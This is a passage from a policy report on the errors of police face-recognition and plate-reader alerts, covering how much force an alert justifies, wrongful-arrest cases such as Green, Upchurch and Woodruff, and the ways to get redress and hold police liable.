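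Deleting old entries would be a poor solution because it would remove valid records and could miss a warrant that a judge cancelled yesterday. On the second day of the 2025 carnival, cameras flagged a man whom the courts had wanted since October 2015 for harassing a woman, and officers arrested him. His record was nearly ten years old and still valid. The Met prepares a watchlist for each deployment and could check every entry against the courts' current records then. With about 15,500 entries, software would have to do most of the checking. After an alert, an officer could confirm the matched record before making an arrest. This takes less effort than confirming thousands of records in advance, and would also catch any change made since the watchlist was checked.

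### Wanted people found

The case for live recognition is that it finds people whom the police have failed to find in other ways. More than a quarter of the 962 arrests in the year to September 2025 involved violence against women and girls, including suspected rape, strangulation and domestic abuse. In Lewisham in July 2025, a camera flagged a registered sex offender whom an ordinary patrol would probably not have noticed. A court order barred him from using software that hides his browsing history, and officers found such an app on his phone or computer. He received a 20-month prison sentence.

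These are the Met's results for the year beside its errors:

| Outcome | Number | Per million faces scanned |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests | 962 | About 320 |
| False alerts | 10 | About 3 |
| People stopped because of a false alert | 6 | About 2 |
| Arrests because of a false alert | 0 | 0 |

The Met says officers spoke to each of the six for less than five minutes. On these figures, the police made 160 arrests for every person they stopped because the software misidentified them. Few of the plate-reader systems described earlier could match that ratio, and each mistaken stop did far less harm than those in Aurora or Toledo.

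The table leaves out harms to people whom the cameras recognised correctly but who had done nothing wrong, harms to people stopped because of a bad record, and the loss of privacy for the three million people scanned. Carlo told the court that she stays away from protests where the cameras are in use. The table may also overstate the benefit, because police would eventually have caught some of the 962 without the cameras. Nobody has published an estimate of how many. Comparing similar districts with and without deployments would help, if the Met counted all arrests of wanted people in both, not only those that began with an alert.

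People who have thought about the risks seem willing to accept live face recognition under certain conditions. In *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) brought together 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and four academics to discuss racial bias in 13 uses of AI. All three groups that assessed live recognition rated it a medium risk, to be used only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks. Most participants were already working with the police on racial equality, so the ratings don't measure public opinion.

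### Moving the system to new places

London's police are expanding live face recognition based on these results. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, the Met fixed cameras to lampposts and similar structures and monitored them remotely. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is about 370 arrests per million people, close to the Met's overall rate. The Met planned to put similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

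The Met's results don't carry over to every place. The railway trial scanned 500,000 faces and led to no arrests, whereas the Met's rate would have produced about 160. Wanted people may use those stations less, or the list may have been much shorter. The police spent £320,000 on the trial. A force considering live recognition should first run a short trial with its own list at the intended location, and decide beforehand how many arrests would justify continuing.

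The British government is testing live recognition at ports with a much narrower list, which contains only people subject to a deportation order. According to Biometric Update's *UK Home Office live facial recognition adoption begins with PoC at ports*, the system must use a threshold above 0.64 and have a "false alert rate" below one in 1,000. The target needs to specify whether that means per 1,000 faces or per 1,000 alerts. One false alert per 1,000 faces would be about 300 times the Met's actual rate. A port with 10,000 passengers a day could have nearly ten false alerts daily and still comply, and since few people under deportation orders are likely to pass on any given day, most of the alerts could be wrong. One per 1,000 alerts would be stricter than anything the Met has achieved over a full year.

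In November 2026 the Met also began a trial in which 100 officers carry handheld face recognition devices, according to Big Brother Watch (2026), which objects that police can scan people without their consent. Because officers choose whom to scan, we can't predict much about the results from the low error rate of the street cameras. The results will depend on whom officers choose, how good the picture is and how many faces the device searches.

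Officers with a handheld device also need a rule for when the person's documents contradict the match. Thompson had a passport photograph on his phone, and the officers already doubted the alert, but he still faced the threat of arrest. A workable rule would end the stop when the person shows a credible identity document, unless the officer has a specific reason to think the document is false. The match can't be that reason, because the document calls it into question.

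## Deciding how much force an alert justifies

Whether an alert is right and how officers should respond to it are separate questions. Police can be certain that a car is stolen and still have no reason to point guns at the people inside, who may include a child or someone who bought the car in good faith.

### A scale of responses

Los Angeles police use three kinds of vehicle stop, according to *Chinaryan v. City of Los Angeles* (2024), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In a traffic stop, the occupants usually stay in the car while two officers walk up to the doors. In what the department calls an investigatory stop, officers stay behind cover, such as the bulletproof doors of a police car, and order the occupants to get out, lift their clothing and turn round to show whether they have a weapon in their waistband. The officers normally keep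 their guns holstered. In a high-risk stop, officers draw their guns and make the suspect lie face down.

With three milder responses added, these make a scale of six steps. The last column is a proposal based on the checks described earlier.

| Response | What officers do | What they should confirm first |
|---|---|---|
| Note it | Record the alert and carry on | Nothing |
| Follow and observe | Keep the car in view from a distance | The text of the alert matches the plate |
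| Approach a parked car | Look at the plate and the vehicle identification number, and talk to anyone inside | The state and vehicle type also match the record |
| Ordinary stop | Pull the car over and walk up to the doors | A live query also still shows the record |
| Investigatory stop | Order people out from behind cover, with guns holstered | The entering agency also confirms the record, if officers can keep the car in view meanwhile |
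| High-risk stop | Draw guns and make people lie on the ground | There is also a specific reason to think these people are dangerous |

Each step up to an investigatory stop requires more certainty about the car. A high-risk stop also requires information about the people inside, which a plate number can't provide.

The record behind an alert can sometimes justify a high-risk stop, for example if robbers took the car at gunpoint an hour ago. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General notes that officers use what they find when verifying the plate to decide whether such a stop is necessary. A record of alleged violence needs the most careful confirmation because officers will use the most force if they believe it. Police in Wisconsin stopped Amber Newell at gunpoint because an outdated record linked her car to a homicide.

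When a car is reported stolen, officers may reasonably prefer an investigatory stop to an ordinary one because they have no cover when they walk up to its doors. An ordinary stop suits alerts about matters such as lapsed insurance.

### Brandon Upchurch

Police in Toledo, Ohio, reprimanded an officer for failing to check an alert but approved the force he then used. On 11 April 2024, a Flock camera misread a 7 on Brandon Upchurch's plate as a 2. The misread number belonged to a tan Chevrolet Malibu, but Upchurch was driving a red Dodge pickup, Atlanta Black Star reports. Adrian Wilson, an officer with a police dog, found the truck and pulled it over.

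Upchurch told Face2Face Africa that the officers "instantly came out with the guns drawn". According to the outlet's description of the body camera footage, they ordered him out several times, then repeatedly told him to get on the ground while he kept asking why they had stopped him. An officer released the dog as Upchurch moved from the curb and started to kneel. In the text published with the video, *Albion and Hood K-9 Contact 04/11/2024*, Toledo police wrote that he was "not fully compliant". Atlanta Black Star's *'Get the… Off Me!'* (2025) reports that he was complying. Both may be partly right, since it seems that he was slow to obey but was obeying when the dog reached him.

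The dog injured Upchurch, and police jailed him for several hours. They charged him with obstructing official business and resisting arrest, according to Briefly's *A $7.5 billion cop-tech darling runs headfirst into human consequences*, a summary of a Business Insider report. The charges were later dropped. He sued and agreed to a settlement, which da Costa puts at $35,000 in *The $7.5 Billion Death Trap*.

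The local television station WTOL reported that the police chief found Wilson had followed the department's guidelines on force, so he was not disciplined for using the dog. He was reprimanded for not comparing the plate with the alert.

It is fair to judge an officer's force by what he believed at the time, and Wilson believed that the truck was stolen. But reviewers still have to ask whether the force would have been reasonable if he had been right. Setting a dog on a car thief who asks questions and then starts to kneel isn't obviously reasonable. The department's rules evidently allowed it, so a reprimand about checking plates wouldn't protect the next driver whose plate really is on the list.

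### Denise Green and the unconfirmed alert

The leading court ruling on force after a plate-reader alert is the Ninth Circuit's *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014). Late on 30 March 2009, a camera on a police car in San Francisco misread the plate on Denise Green's burgundy Lexus as 5SOW750 instead of 5SOW350. Green, who was driving, was a 47-year-old Black woman with no criminal record.

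The photograph was too blurry to read. The officers in that car had a suspect in custody, so they radioed the alert to other officers and asked dispatch to check the number. Dispatch replied that 5SOW750 was wanted and belonged to a gray GMC truck. Sergeant Ja Han Kim, who was nearby, saw the Lexus pass and noticed that the first three characters of its plate matched. He followed it and stopped behind it at a red light, but never read the whole plate.

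Kim waited for backup and then made a high-risk stop. At least four officers pointed guns, including a shotgun, at Denise Green. Kim handcuffed her while she was kneeling, although she had knee problems and needed help to get up. He ran her full plate only after officers had searched her and the car, and then learned that nobody had reported the Lexus stolen. Her lawyer said she had counselling and missed several weeks of work, according to the ABA Journal's *City faces suit over police stop based on license-plate reader error*.

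San Francisco's officers were supposed to check both that the plate on the car matched the alert and that the number was wanted. The crew with the camera confirmed that the number was wanted, but nobody checked that the plate matched. The department had no rule on who should do this, and Kim assumed that the camera crew had done it.

A trial judge dismissed the lawsuit, calling this a reasonable mistake made in good faith. The appeals court reversed the decision and left three questions to a jury:

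- **Was there reasonable suspicion for the stop?** The city didn't dispute that an unconfirmed alert is not enough by itself. A jury had to decide whether Kim could reasonably rely on a check that nobody had told him about. The city argued that a Lexus with a truck's plate pointed to a further crime, since thieves switch plates. The court thought the mismatch arguably called for more investigation, because the cameras often made such mistakes.
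- **Did the stop amount to an arrest?** If it did, police needed probable cause. The court had allowed such intrusive tactics in a brief stop only in special circumstances, such as a suspect who resists, information that the suspect is armed, or a violent crime that has just happened or is about to. None of these applied.
- **Was the force excessive?** A jury could find that suspicion of car theft did not make Denise Green a threat. She was alone, obedient and outnumbered. The officers could at least have held their guns at "low ready", pointed downward and not at her.

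The ruling means that police can't count on a judge to dismiss a case like Denise Green's just because the alert was for a stolen car. But the court did not find that the police had broken the law, and it refused to rule for Green without a trial.

### When the plate really is on the list

In a later Ninth Circuit case, *Brown v. County of San Bernardino* (2023), the police had confirmed the alert, but the officers' use of force was still in question. Officers in Chino, California, stopped Elise Brown, who was 83 and weighed 117 pounds, in her own car. A dispatcher had found her plate listed as stolen and had contacted the county sheriff's department.

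Brown's claim of unlawful arrest failed because the match had been confirmed. Denise Green's case had involved an unconfirmed match, so officers could not have learned from it that acting on a confirmed one might be unlawful. Brown's claim of excessive force survived. The judges thought it reasonable to order her out and find out whether she was armed, but a jury could find it unreasonable to make her kneel and handcuff her once the officers knew she wasn't.

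Confirming the record therefore helped the officers defend the stop but not everything they did during it. The ruling isn't a binding precedent, and one of the three judges dissented on force. He said that Brown spent at most three minutes in handcuffs and that the officers had held their guns at low ready, as the earlier ruling had suggested. Lexipol's *No Qualified Immunity*, however, reports that at least three officers aimed their guns at her. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

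In 2024 the Ninth Circuit extended the point in Hasmik Chinaryan's case, which involved no plate reader. The state had issued the wrong plates for her family's black Suburban limousine, and a sergeant looking for a stolen vehicle of the same kind noticed that the plates belonged to a Dodge Ram. About a dozen officers and a helicopter stopped her, though she had driven normally for ten minutes with police behind her. She lay on the road at gunpoint, and her teenage daughter was so frightened that she wet herself. They stayed in handcuffs for about nine minutes after the error became apparent.

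The court held that the law already made clear that officers could be liable for a high-risk stop based only on reasonable suspicion of car theft. The judges noted that even if the car had been the stolen one, the theft was two nights old and the people inside might have had nothing to do with it. But they again refused to set a fixed rule and left a jury to decide whether the danger that goes with any stolen car could justify these tactics. A jury had already found for the city over the same stop, under instructions that the officers had followed official policy. According to PacerMonitor, the trial judge postponed the second trial in May 2025 to ask whether a verdict against the officers would conflict with the first verdict.

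Police departments have set firmer rules than the court did. Two days after the ruling, the LAPD's *High-Risk Stops Based Solely on Belief That Vehicle May Be Stolen* (2024) told officers not to make a high-risk stop on suspicion of theft alone. They also need a specific sign of danger, such as a visible weapon, a threat, a refusal to obey or a preceding pursuit. The Sacramento Police Department's *High-Risk Vehicle Stops* (2024) also restricted the tactic. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *High-Risk Stop Tactics* (2025) requires deputies to identify a specific threat before even handcuffing people during a stolen-car investigation. Officers on the road can follow a firm rule more easily than the court's approach, because they can't know what a jury will find reasonable years later.

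### The police case for high-risk stops

In *Can Officers Use High-Risk Vehicle Stop Tactics*, a discussion for police officers, Louis (2024) predicted that the Chinaryan ruling would "challenge conventional law enforcement training". Officers are trained this way because the driver of a stolen car may be armed or wanted for a more serious crime, and they often can't see how many people are inside, especially at night or through tinted glass. Drawing several guns may also persuade a driver not to fight, and an officer who waits to see a weapon may be too late. The dissenting judge in Brown's case warned that the decision could discourage police from pursuing serious crimes.

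The Los Angeles audit contains some data on how often these dangers are real. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General found 68 stops that began with an alert and led to arrests in August and September 2025:

| What happened | Number |
|---|---|
| Officers used high-risk tactics | 46 |
| Charges for stealing or taking a vehicle | 49 |
| Charges for evading police | 4 |
| Charges for having a gun as a convicted felon | 3 |
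| Pursuits | 9 |

About 4% of these stops led to gun charges. With so few cases, the long-run rate could be anywhere from 1% to 12%. The 4% also leaves out drivers who had a gun but faced a different charge. There may be a few of them, since the other charges included robbery and assault with a deadly weapon.

Suspects fled more often. Five of the nine pursuits ended with the suspects surrendering without incident. Three involved a chase on foot. In one of these, officers forced the suspect to the ground, and in another, the suspect had damaged the car by driving erratically. The highway patrol took over the ninth pursuit, which also ended in a surrender. Drawing guns would not have prevented most of these pursuits, because drivers who speed away do so before officers can order anyone out of the car.

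High-risk tactics were much more common than either danger. If the auditors listed one charge per stop, at most 19 stops led to a charge other than taking a vehicle, so at least 27 of the 46 high-risk stops led only to a charge of taking a vehicle. The department had restricted high-risk tactics a year earlier. Officers may still have followed the rule in those stops, because a driver who refused to get out might face only that charge. The auditors didn't report why officers chose high-risk tactics, but the department could find out from the video of the 46 stops.

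The audit also doesn't show how often officers held innocent drivers at gunpoint, because the auditors watched video only of stops that ended in arrest. If officers had stopped all 161 cars that turned out not to be stolen, and had used high-risk tactics as often as in the arrests, about 109 of those stops would have been high-risk. If they had cleared most of the cars by computer instead, there could have been very few high-risk stops.

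### Comparing two rules

A department can still estimate what it would gain by changing its rule. Suppose its officers stop every car after a correctly read alert, and the current rule has them make a high-risk stop each time. Under the new rule, they would make an investigatory stop with guns holstered unless they saw a specific sign of danger.

The example needs four assumptions, and only the first has any data behind it:

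1. Of 100 cars, 68 are stolen and 32 are not, as in the Los Angeles alerts with known outcomes.
2. Every car has someone in it, and police recover every stolen car under both rules.
3. Under the second rule, officers see a sign of danger in 20% of the stolen cars and, mistakenly, in 5% of the others.
4. One serious injury to an officer is as bad as holding the occupants of 100 innocent cars at gunpoint.

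Under the first rule, officers hold innocent people at gunpoint in 32 cars, or about one for every two stolen cars recovered. Under the second they do so in 1.6 cars, or about one for every 40 recovered. The second rule spares the people in about 30 innocent cars, but officers also stop 54 stolen cars without drawing their guns. The first rule is better only if this adds enough danger:

*extra risk that reverses the choice = innocent cars spared ÷ (stolen cars stopped without guns × 100)*

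That comes to 0.56%, or about one additional serious injury for every 180 of these stops. The table gives the result for other levels of precision.

| Share of alerts that are right | Innocent cars at gunpoint per 100 stolen cars recovered: first rule | Second rule | Extra risk per stop that reverses the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.3 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 68% | 47 | 2.4 | 1 in 180 |
| 50% | 100 | 5 | 1 in 84 |
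| 20% | 400 | 20 | 1 in 21 |

An extra risk of one in 180 seems high. If 4% of the people in stolen cars are armed, about one in seven of those armed people would have to seriously injure an officer who would have been safe with a drawn gun. Officers in an investigatory stop are still behind cover and can draw their guns if they see a weapon. But the result depends heavily on the fourth assumption. Someone who thinks an officer's injury is as bad as 1,000 gunpoint stops would switch to the first rule at an extra risk of one in 1,800, and the Los Angeles figures can't rule out a risk that small. Police departments could narrow down the extra risk by publishing officer injuries for each type of stop.

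The example leaves out several things that favour the second rule. Officers with their guns out may shoot someone by mistake, and some people in stolen cars are innocent too. The share of wrong alerts may also be higher among cars on the road, because an owner who has recovered a stolen car is likely to be driving it. In Los Angeles, officers recovered 337 stolen cars but made only 68 stops that led to arrests, so most of the stolen cars were probably parked and empty.

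Better records reduce the harm under both rules. If confirmation with the entering agency removed three-quarters of the wrong alerts, police following the first rule would hold the occupants of 12 innocent cars at gunpoint per 100 recoveries instead of 47. This also weakens the numerical case for the second rule, because it would protect fewer innocent people. But a more reliable alert wouldn't make a driver more dangerous, which is why the courts treat the alert's reliability and the driver's dangerousness as separate questions.

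### Sending a drone

Drones could make the second step on the scale, following and observing, much easier. Several cities have agreed to use an automated drone system from Flock Safety that can follow cars, according to *Being Followed By A Drone While Driving?* (Clark, 2026). *Flock Aerodome Software Updates Fall 2025* (Flock Safety, 2025) describes a drone that keeps up with a car by itself while an operator confirms the plate. The company suggests that officers could then delay a high-speed chase until they are in position.

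It is less clear whether drones take off without a human decision. Flock Safety's *Best Public Safety Drones for Law Enforcement and Emergency* advertises aerial coverage that "activates automatically alongside ground-level detection", which could mean that a plate alert launches a drone automatically. But Flock Safety also quotes a police lieutenant in Dunwoody, Georgia, who describes an analyst or officer seeing the alert, sending the drone within a few seconds and directing patrol officers while it follows the car. San Francisco, where police stopped Denise Green, also has human pilots, who work from a central location (Lawrence, 2026, *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take*).

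In Dunwoody, the drone supplements the patrol response. The same was true in Greeley, Colorado, where police tracked a stolen car partly by drone and then stopped it on a highway. No department seems to have published counts of high-risk stops from before and after it began using drones, so the claim that drones reduce force is plausible but untested.

Drones may also increase the number of stops. The campaign group EFF objects to police using them as flying plate readers, and Flock's software can check plates against a hot list during a flight. A drone sent after one car could therefore produce alerts, some of them wrong, about other cars.

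Whether a drone prevents an armed stop depends on what officers do while it is in the air. In Toledo, an operator who compared the picture with the record would have seen a red pickup instead of the tan Malibu the record listed. That would have helped Upchurch only if Wilson had been required to wait for the comparison before pulling him over. A department could require officers to wait whenever a drone has the car in view, since the usual reason for hurrying, that the car might get away, is then much weaker. The drone can't show that a record is out of date, so someone still has to call the agency that entered the record while the drone follows the car.

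## Release, redress and legal liability after a mistake

Police who discover that they have arrested the wrong person can't always let that person go. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff after a facial recognition search and a photo lineup, and the investigator realised the same day that Woodruff was innocent. Prosecutors took another 19 days to drop the charges.

### Getting an innocent person out

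The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) gives a timeline of the case, drawn largely from the investigator's testimony. Officers arrested Woodruff for carjacking on the morning of 16 February 2023. LaShauntia Oliver, who led the investigation, saw at once that Woodruff was eight months pregnant and had a large rose tattoo on her arm, neither of which matched the woman in the surveillance video.

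Oliver told a superior, who instructed her to ask briefly about Woodruff's alibi. She asked at about 3 p.m., and Woodruff went to a cell. Oliver then phoned the prosecutor's office to get the warrant dismissed but couldn't reach anyone. At Woodruff's first court hearing that day, Oliver told the magistrate that police had the wrong person. The magistrate replied that only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss the warrant, and released Woodruff on a bond that required no payment up front. Woodruff left at 7 p.m. and went to hospital with contractions.

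The case continued anyway. Oliver says she told the prosecutor about the mistake the next morning. A day later she applied for a warrant to search Woodruff's phone records, without mentioning the pregnancy or the tattoo. A judge signed the warrant, but police never used it. At a hearing on 27 February a different prosecutor said he had no information about a mistake, and the charges stood until 7 March.

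Two changes would have shortened this. A prosecutor with the power to dismiss a case should be reachable at any hour, as agencies that enter records in the NCIC already must be under FBI rules. An officer who concludes that the suspect is innocent should put that in the case file, where the next prosecutor will see it.

The Constitution sets no useful deadline for releasing someone held by mistake. In *Baker v. McCollan* (1979), police had arrested a Texas man on a warrant meant for his brother, who had been using his name. The sheriff's staff held him over a New Year weekend and released him after comparing him with a photograph of the wanted man. The Supreme Court ruled that three days in the sheriff's jail did not violate his right to due process, though it accepted that a longer detention despite repeated protests might.

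A department can set its own time limit for a first check, such as one hour, and have someone who took no part in the arrest do it. The check depends on the kind of mistake. If the warrant is for somebody else, fingerprints, a date of birth or a photograph will often settle it, and police can release the person while leaving the warrant in force. Fingerprints would not have helped Woodruff, because the warrant did name her. In a case like hers, someone has to compare the person with the evidence and look into the alibi, and if that confirms the mistake, the warrant itself has to be withdrawn. A quick check takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to believe the person's claim, which guilty people also make.

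### Clearing the arrest

The man Payne calls "Nick" was an assistant manager at a supermarket in Jacksonville, Florida. Sheriff's deputies handcuffed him in front of customers and colleagues and accused him of using the internet to entice a 13-year-old girl. He was innocent. The case cost him $45,000, and a court order kept him from his daughter for a time. A judge later ordered the authorities to expunge the records of the case, but a police report survived.

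Information about an arrest may be in the police report, the jail's booking system, the court file, and the state and FBI criminal histories, and an expungement order works only if every office that holds a copy acts on it. But WUSF's *AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026) reports that the authorities have wiped the record of Robert Dillon, whom a Florida face search also misidentified.

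Once an agency accepts that an arrest was a mistake, it should do the following itself, without waiting for a petition:

1. Correct the record or withdraw the match that led to the arrest, and run a new query to confirm that the error is gone.
2. Ask the prosecutor to dismiss the charges and the court to cancel the warrant.
3. List every office that received the arrest data, and get written confirmation from each that it has deleted its copy.
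4. Remove the booking photograph from face recognition galleries.
5. Tell the person in writing which record or match was wrong, who made the mistake and what has changed.
6. Pay the person's documented costs.

The fourth step is easy to forget. Face searches led police to Woodruff and to Alain Vizcay Osorio through old booking photographs. A wrongful arrest that leaves a new photograph in the gallery therefore makes the same person more likely to come up in later searches.

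Florida law requires the arresting agency to apply for removal of its own and other non-court records once the agency or a court has determined that an arrest was a mistake. The requirement doesn't cover the court's file, which is one reason a single request may not clear every record.

Complete deletion would destroy records that the person may need in order to sue and that the department needs in order to learn from the error. Before deleting the records, the department should give the person a full copy and keep a sealed one that officers can't find by searching for the person's name. The letter in the fifth step should carry a reference number that any officer can check by radio. Amber Newell had papers showing that police had released her car, but the officers who stopped her still relied on the computer record.

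### Thousands of students at once

Arrest records can harm people long after prosecutors have dropped a case. In spring 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) terminated thousands of foreign students' records in SEVIS, the database that tracks their permission to study in the United States. Universities told students to stop working, and some students left the country.

Officials described the process at a hearing in Washington on 29 April 2025, in a suit by Akshar Patel, a student in Texas. Between 10 and 20 employees had run the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through the NCIC and got about 6,400 hits. One spreadsheet of hits listed 734 students, including Patel. A Homeland Security official replied "Please terminate all in SEVIS" within 24 hours of receiving it, which allowed at most about two minutes per student.

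Patel's hit came from a 2018 reckless driving charge that prosecutors had dropped. The database also showed that the charge was dropped, so the data was correct and officials drew the wrong conclusion from it. Judge Ana Reyes said, "All of this could have been avoided if someone had taken a beat." Under the federal rule on criminal activity, a student loses status after a conviction for a violent crime that carries a possible sentence of more than a year. A hit can come from something much less serious, such as an arrest that never led to a charge.

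A proper review of the 6,400 hits, at 15 minutes each, would have taken only 1,600 hours, or two working weeks for 20 people. Software could have shortened the work by setting aside every case that had ended without a conviction.

After judges in dozens of lawsuits ordered ICE to restore students' records, government lawyers announced on 25 April that ICE would reactivate them while it wrote a new policy. Until the policy was ready, they said, ICE would not terminate records solely because of an NCIC hit. In May a federal judge in California barred the government from arresting affected students nationwide on this basis while the case continued.

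ICE could reactivate a student's record in moments, but visas that the State Department had revoked stayed revoked. A student whose record was restored could therefore study but might be unable to return after a trip home. A reactivated record also has to be backdated, because a gap of even two weeks could count against the student in a later application. When an agency has made the same mistake in thousands of cases, it should correct every one, including those of people who never found a lawyer. ICE did extend the reactivation beyond the students who had sued.

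### When the list is secret

Patel could at least find out why he had lost his status, but someone on a secret list may never learn that the list is causing their trouble.

Travellers whom officials keep stopping at US airports can apply to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program. Most are stopped because their name resembles one on a watchlist. The department can give them a number to enter when they book, which lets the screening system distinguish them from the person on the list. This works well for mistaken matches but doesn't help someone whom an official put on the list by mistake, because the match is correct.

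In January 2005, police at San Francisco airport handcuffed Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, because she was on the No Fly List, which bars people from boarding flights. Officials let her fly home the next day, but the government then revoked her visa and she could not return to finish her studies.

Ibrahim sued, and the trial in December 2013 revealed the cause. The watchlist nomination form told agents to mark the lists on which the person should *not* be placed, but in November 2004 an FBI agent had marked the ones he meant to choose. He didn't learn of the mistake until lawyers questioned him in 2013. Judge William Alsup ruled for Ibrahim in January 2014, nine years after her arrest, and ordered the government to correct its records everywhere. He wrote that information on a watchlist spreads through government databases "like a bad credit report that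 will never go away". The dispute over her lawyers' fees was still before an appeals court in 2019.

The government argued for years that it could not reveal who was on its lists or why. Secrecy has a real purpose, since telling suspects that they are under investigation may expose an informant or lead them to change their plans. But that reason was weak in Ibrahim's case, because she already knew that she couldn't board a plane, and admitting that an agent had ticked the wrong boxes would not have exposed any source. Ibrahim could not have found the error herself because she had not seen the form. The government could have found it in minutes by asking the agent to look at the form again.

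Redress has improved for US citizens and permanent residents. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal judge in Oregon ruled that the redress program did not give US citizens on the No Fly List a fair way to challenge their listing. Since 2015, citizens and permanent residents who have been refused boarding can learn whether they are on the list, and may get an unclassified summary of the reasons, to which they can respond. Foreigners like Ibrahim still can't find out whether they are listed. The government had also tried to end some lawsuits by removing the person from the list. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court held that removal does not end a case unless the government shows that it will not put the person back for the same reasons.

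A fair remedy for a secret list needs someone outside the agency who can see the whole file, such as a judge or a security-cleared lawyer who argues for the listed person without telling them the secrets. As soon as anyone applies for redress, the official who made the entry should also check it against the original form and evidence. A summary of reasons helps people who can explain a suspicious trip or acquaintance, but only the internal check would have caught a mistake like the one in Ibrahim's case.

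### Evidence found because of a wrong record

US courts often exclude evidence that police obtained through an unconstitutional search, to discourage such searches. The Supreme Court has largely exempted searches that result from record errors.

Phoenix police stopped Isaac Evans for driving the wrong way down a street, and their computer showed a warrant for his arrest. A court had cancelled the warrant 17 days earlier, but apparently nobody at the court had told the sheriff's office. Police arrested him and found marijuana. In *Arizona v. Evans* (1995), the Supreme Court let prosecutors use the marijuana as evidence, reasoning that court clerks have no stake in the outcome of prosecutions, so throwing out evidence would do little to make them more careful.

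*Herring v. United States* (2009) extended this to a mistake by police staff. An investigator in Alabama asked whether Bennie Dean Herring had any warrants, and a clerk in the next county found one on her computer. She went to fetch the paper copy, discovered the warrant had been withdrawn five months earlier, and called back within 10 or 15 minutes. By then officers had arrested Herring and found drugs and a gun. The justices voted five to four to allow the evidence because the error was isolated negligence. The dissenters thought excluding it would give police a reason to keep accurate databases.

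The clerk was in effect doing a hit confirmation, and the officers would have avoided the arrest by waiting for her.

The majority left an exception for systemic errors and for police who are reckless in maintaining a warrant system. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor had likewise written in Evans's case that police could not reasonably rely on a system that "routinely leads to false arrests". A defence lawyer in Los Angeles could cite the 161 false alerts in the audit there, but they might not be enough, since few of them may have led to a stop. The exception also gives departments a reason not to count their errors.

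None of this helps people like Woodruff or Newell. When police search an innocent person and find nothing, there is no evidence to exclude, so the person's only remedy is usually a lawsuit.

### Osorio and Woodruff

A federal law, usually called Section 1983, lets people sue officials who have violated their constitutional rights. Officers can claim qualified immunity, which protects them from paying damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. Showing that a right was clearly established usually requires an earlier case with similar facts. This favours officers when a technology is new, because the first people it harms have no earlier case to cite.

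Two judges have ruled differently in suits over arrests that followed face searches. In August 2025 Judge Judith Levy in Michigan dismissed Woodruff's suit against Oliver. On 6 November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith in Kentucky refused to dismiss Osorio's suit against Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence. According to ID Tech, Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

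| | Osorio | Woodruff |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence besides the face match | None, according to the complaint | The victim picked her from a photo lineup |
| Stage of the case | Early: the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true | Late: the judge looks at the evidence both sides have gathered |
| Argument about face recognition | A match alone can't justify an arrest | Her lawyer chose not to make one |
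| Warrant application | "Good reason" to think a full account would have led to a refusal | No proof that the officer knowingly or recklessly misled anyone |
| Qualified immunity | Refused at this stage | Probably available, in the judge's view |

As alleged, the evidence against Osorio was very thin. After a man tried to cash a fake check at a bank in Florence, Kilmer ran a search with a screenshot from the bank's camera. *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026) reports that the software returned an old booking photograph of Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and also a Facebook profile of a different man. If so, the search result gave Kilmer a reason to doubt the match, and a judge considering the warrant would have wanted to know about the second man. The ruling only lets Osorio continue his lawsuit, and Kilmer may still produce other evidence.

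Woodruff's lawyer argued that Oliver should have investigated further. A 15-minute drive to Woodruff's home would have shown that she was heavily pregnant. Levy replied that a warrant's validity depends on what is in the application, and that Woodruff had cited no law requiring an officer to look for evidence of innocence that the officer didn't know about.

The tattoo was a closer question. Oliver had read a criminal history that listed a tattoo on Woodruff's arm and had seen none on the woman in the video, but she did not mention the discrepancy in the warrant application. Levy thought the omission might have been negligent, but the tattoo could have been small, faded or out of view. Woodruff also objected that the lineup photograph was eight years old. Levy identifies it as a 2015 mugshot, though other accounts describe a driver's license photo. Another detective had prepared the lineup,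 and there was no evidence that Oliver knew the photograph's age.

The ACLU made the most important argument, that the lineup could not confirm the match because a face search selects people who look like the culprit. It also pointed out that the search image was a poor screenshot of a woman in a hat. The search had returned 73 candidates, and the evidence did not show how the examiner had narrowed them to Woodruff. Levy did not dismiss these concerns, and called the arrest "troubling for many reasons". But the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan could not rule on the ACLU's argument, because Woodruff's lawyer said in court that he was not adopting it.

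The two rulings are therefore compatible. They suggest that an officer who arrests someone on a match alone can be sued, but that adding a lineup makes the officer much safer from liability. This gives officers a poor incentive, because a lineup adds little evidence to a match from a large gallery. The next plaintiff in Woodruff's position should make the argument that she declined to make.

That plaintiff may also find it easier to overcome qualified immunity. Michigan and Kentucky are in the same federal appeals circuit, and Levy noted that courts there may look at decisions from within the circuit to decide whether a right is clearly established. One trial judge's preliminary ruling is weak support, but Oliver had no such ruling to cite in 2023.

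### Who pays

Officers almost never pay damages themselves. The legal scholar Joanna Schwartz examined civil rights cases against dozens of American police departments from 2006 to 2011 and found that governments paid about 99.98% of the money plaintiffs received. Qualified immunity therefore does little to protect officers' savings and mainly allows cases to end without anyone paying the victim.

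Cities can't claim qualified immunity, but under Section 1983 they are liable only if their own policy, custom or failure to train or supervise caused the violation, not merely because they employed the officer. This is why plaintiffs have written so much about hiring in recent complaints. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that the city hired the investigator in Dillon's case although another agency had once fired him (it later reinstated him). A written rule against arrests on a match alone shows that the city tried to prevent the mistake, but a city that never enforced the rule may have a custom of ignoring it.

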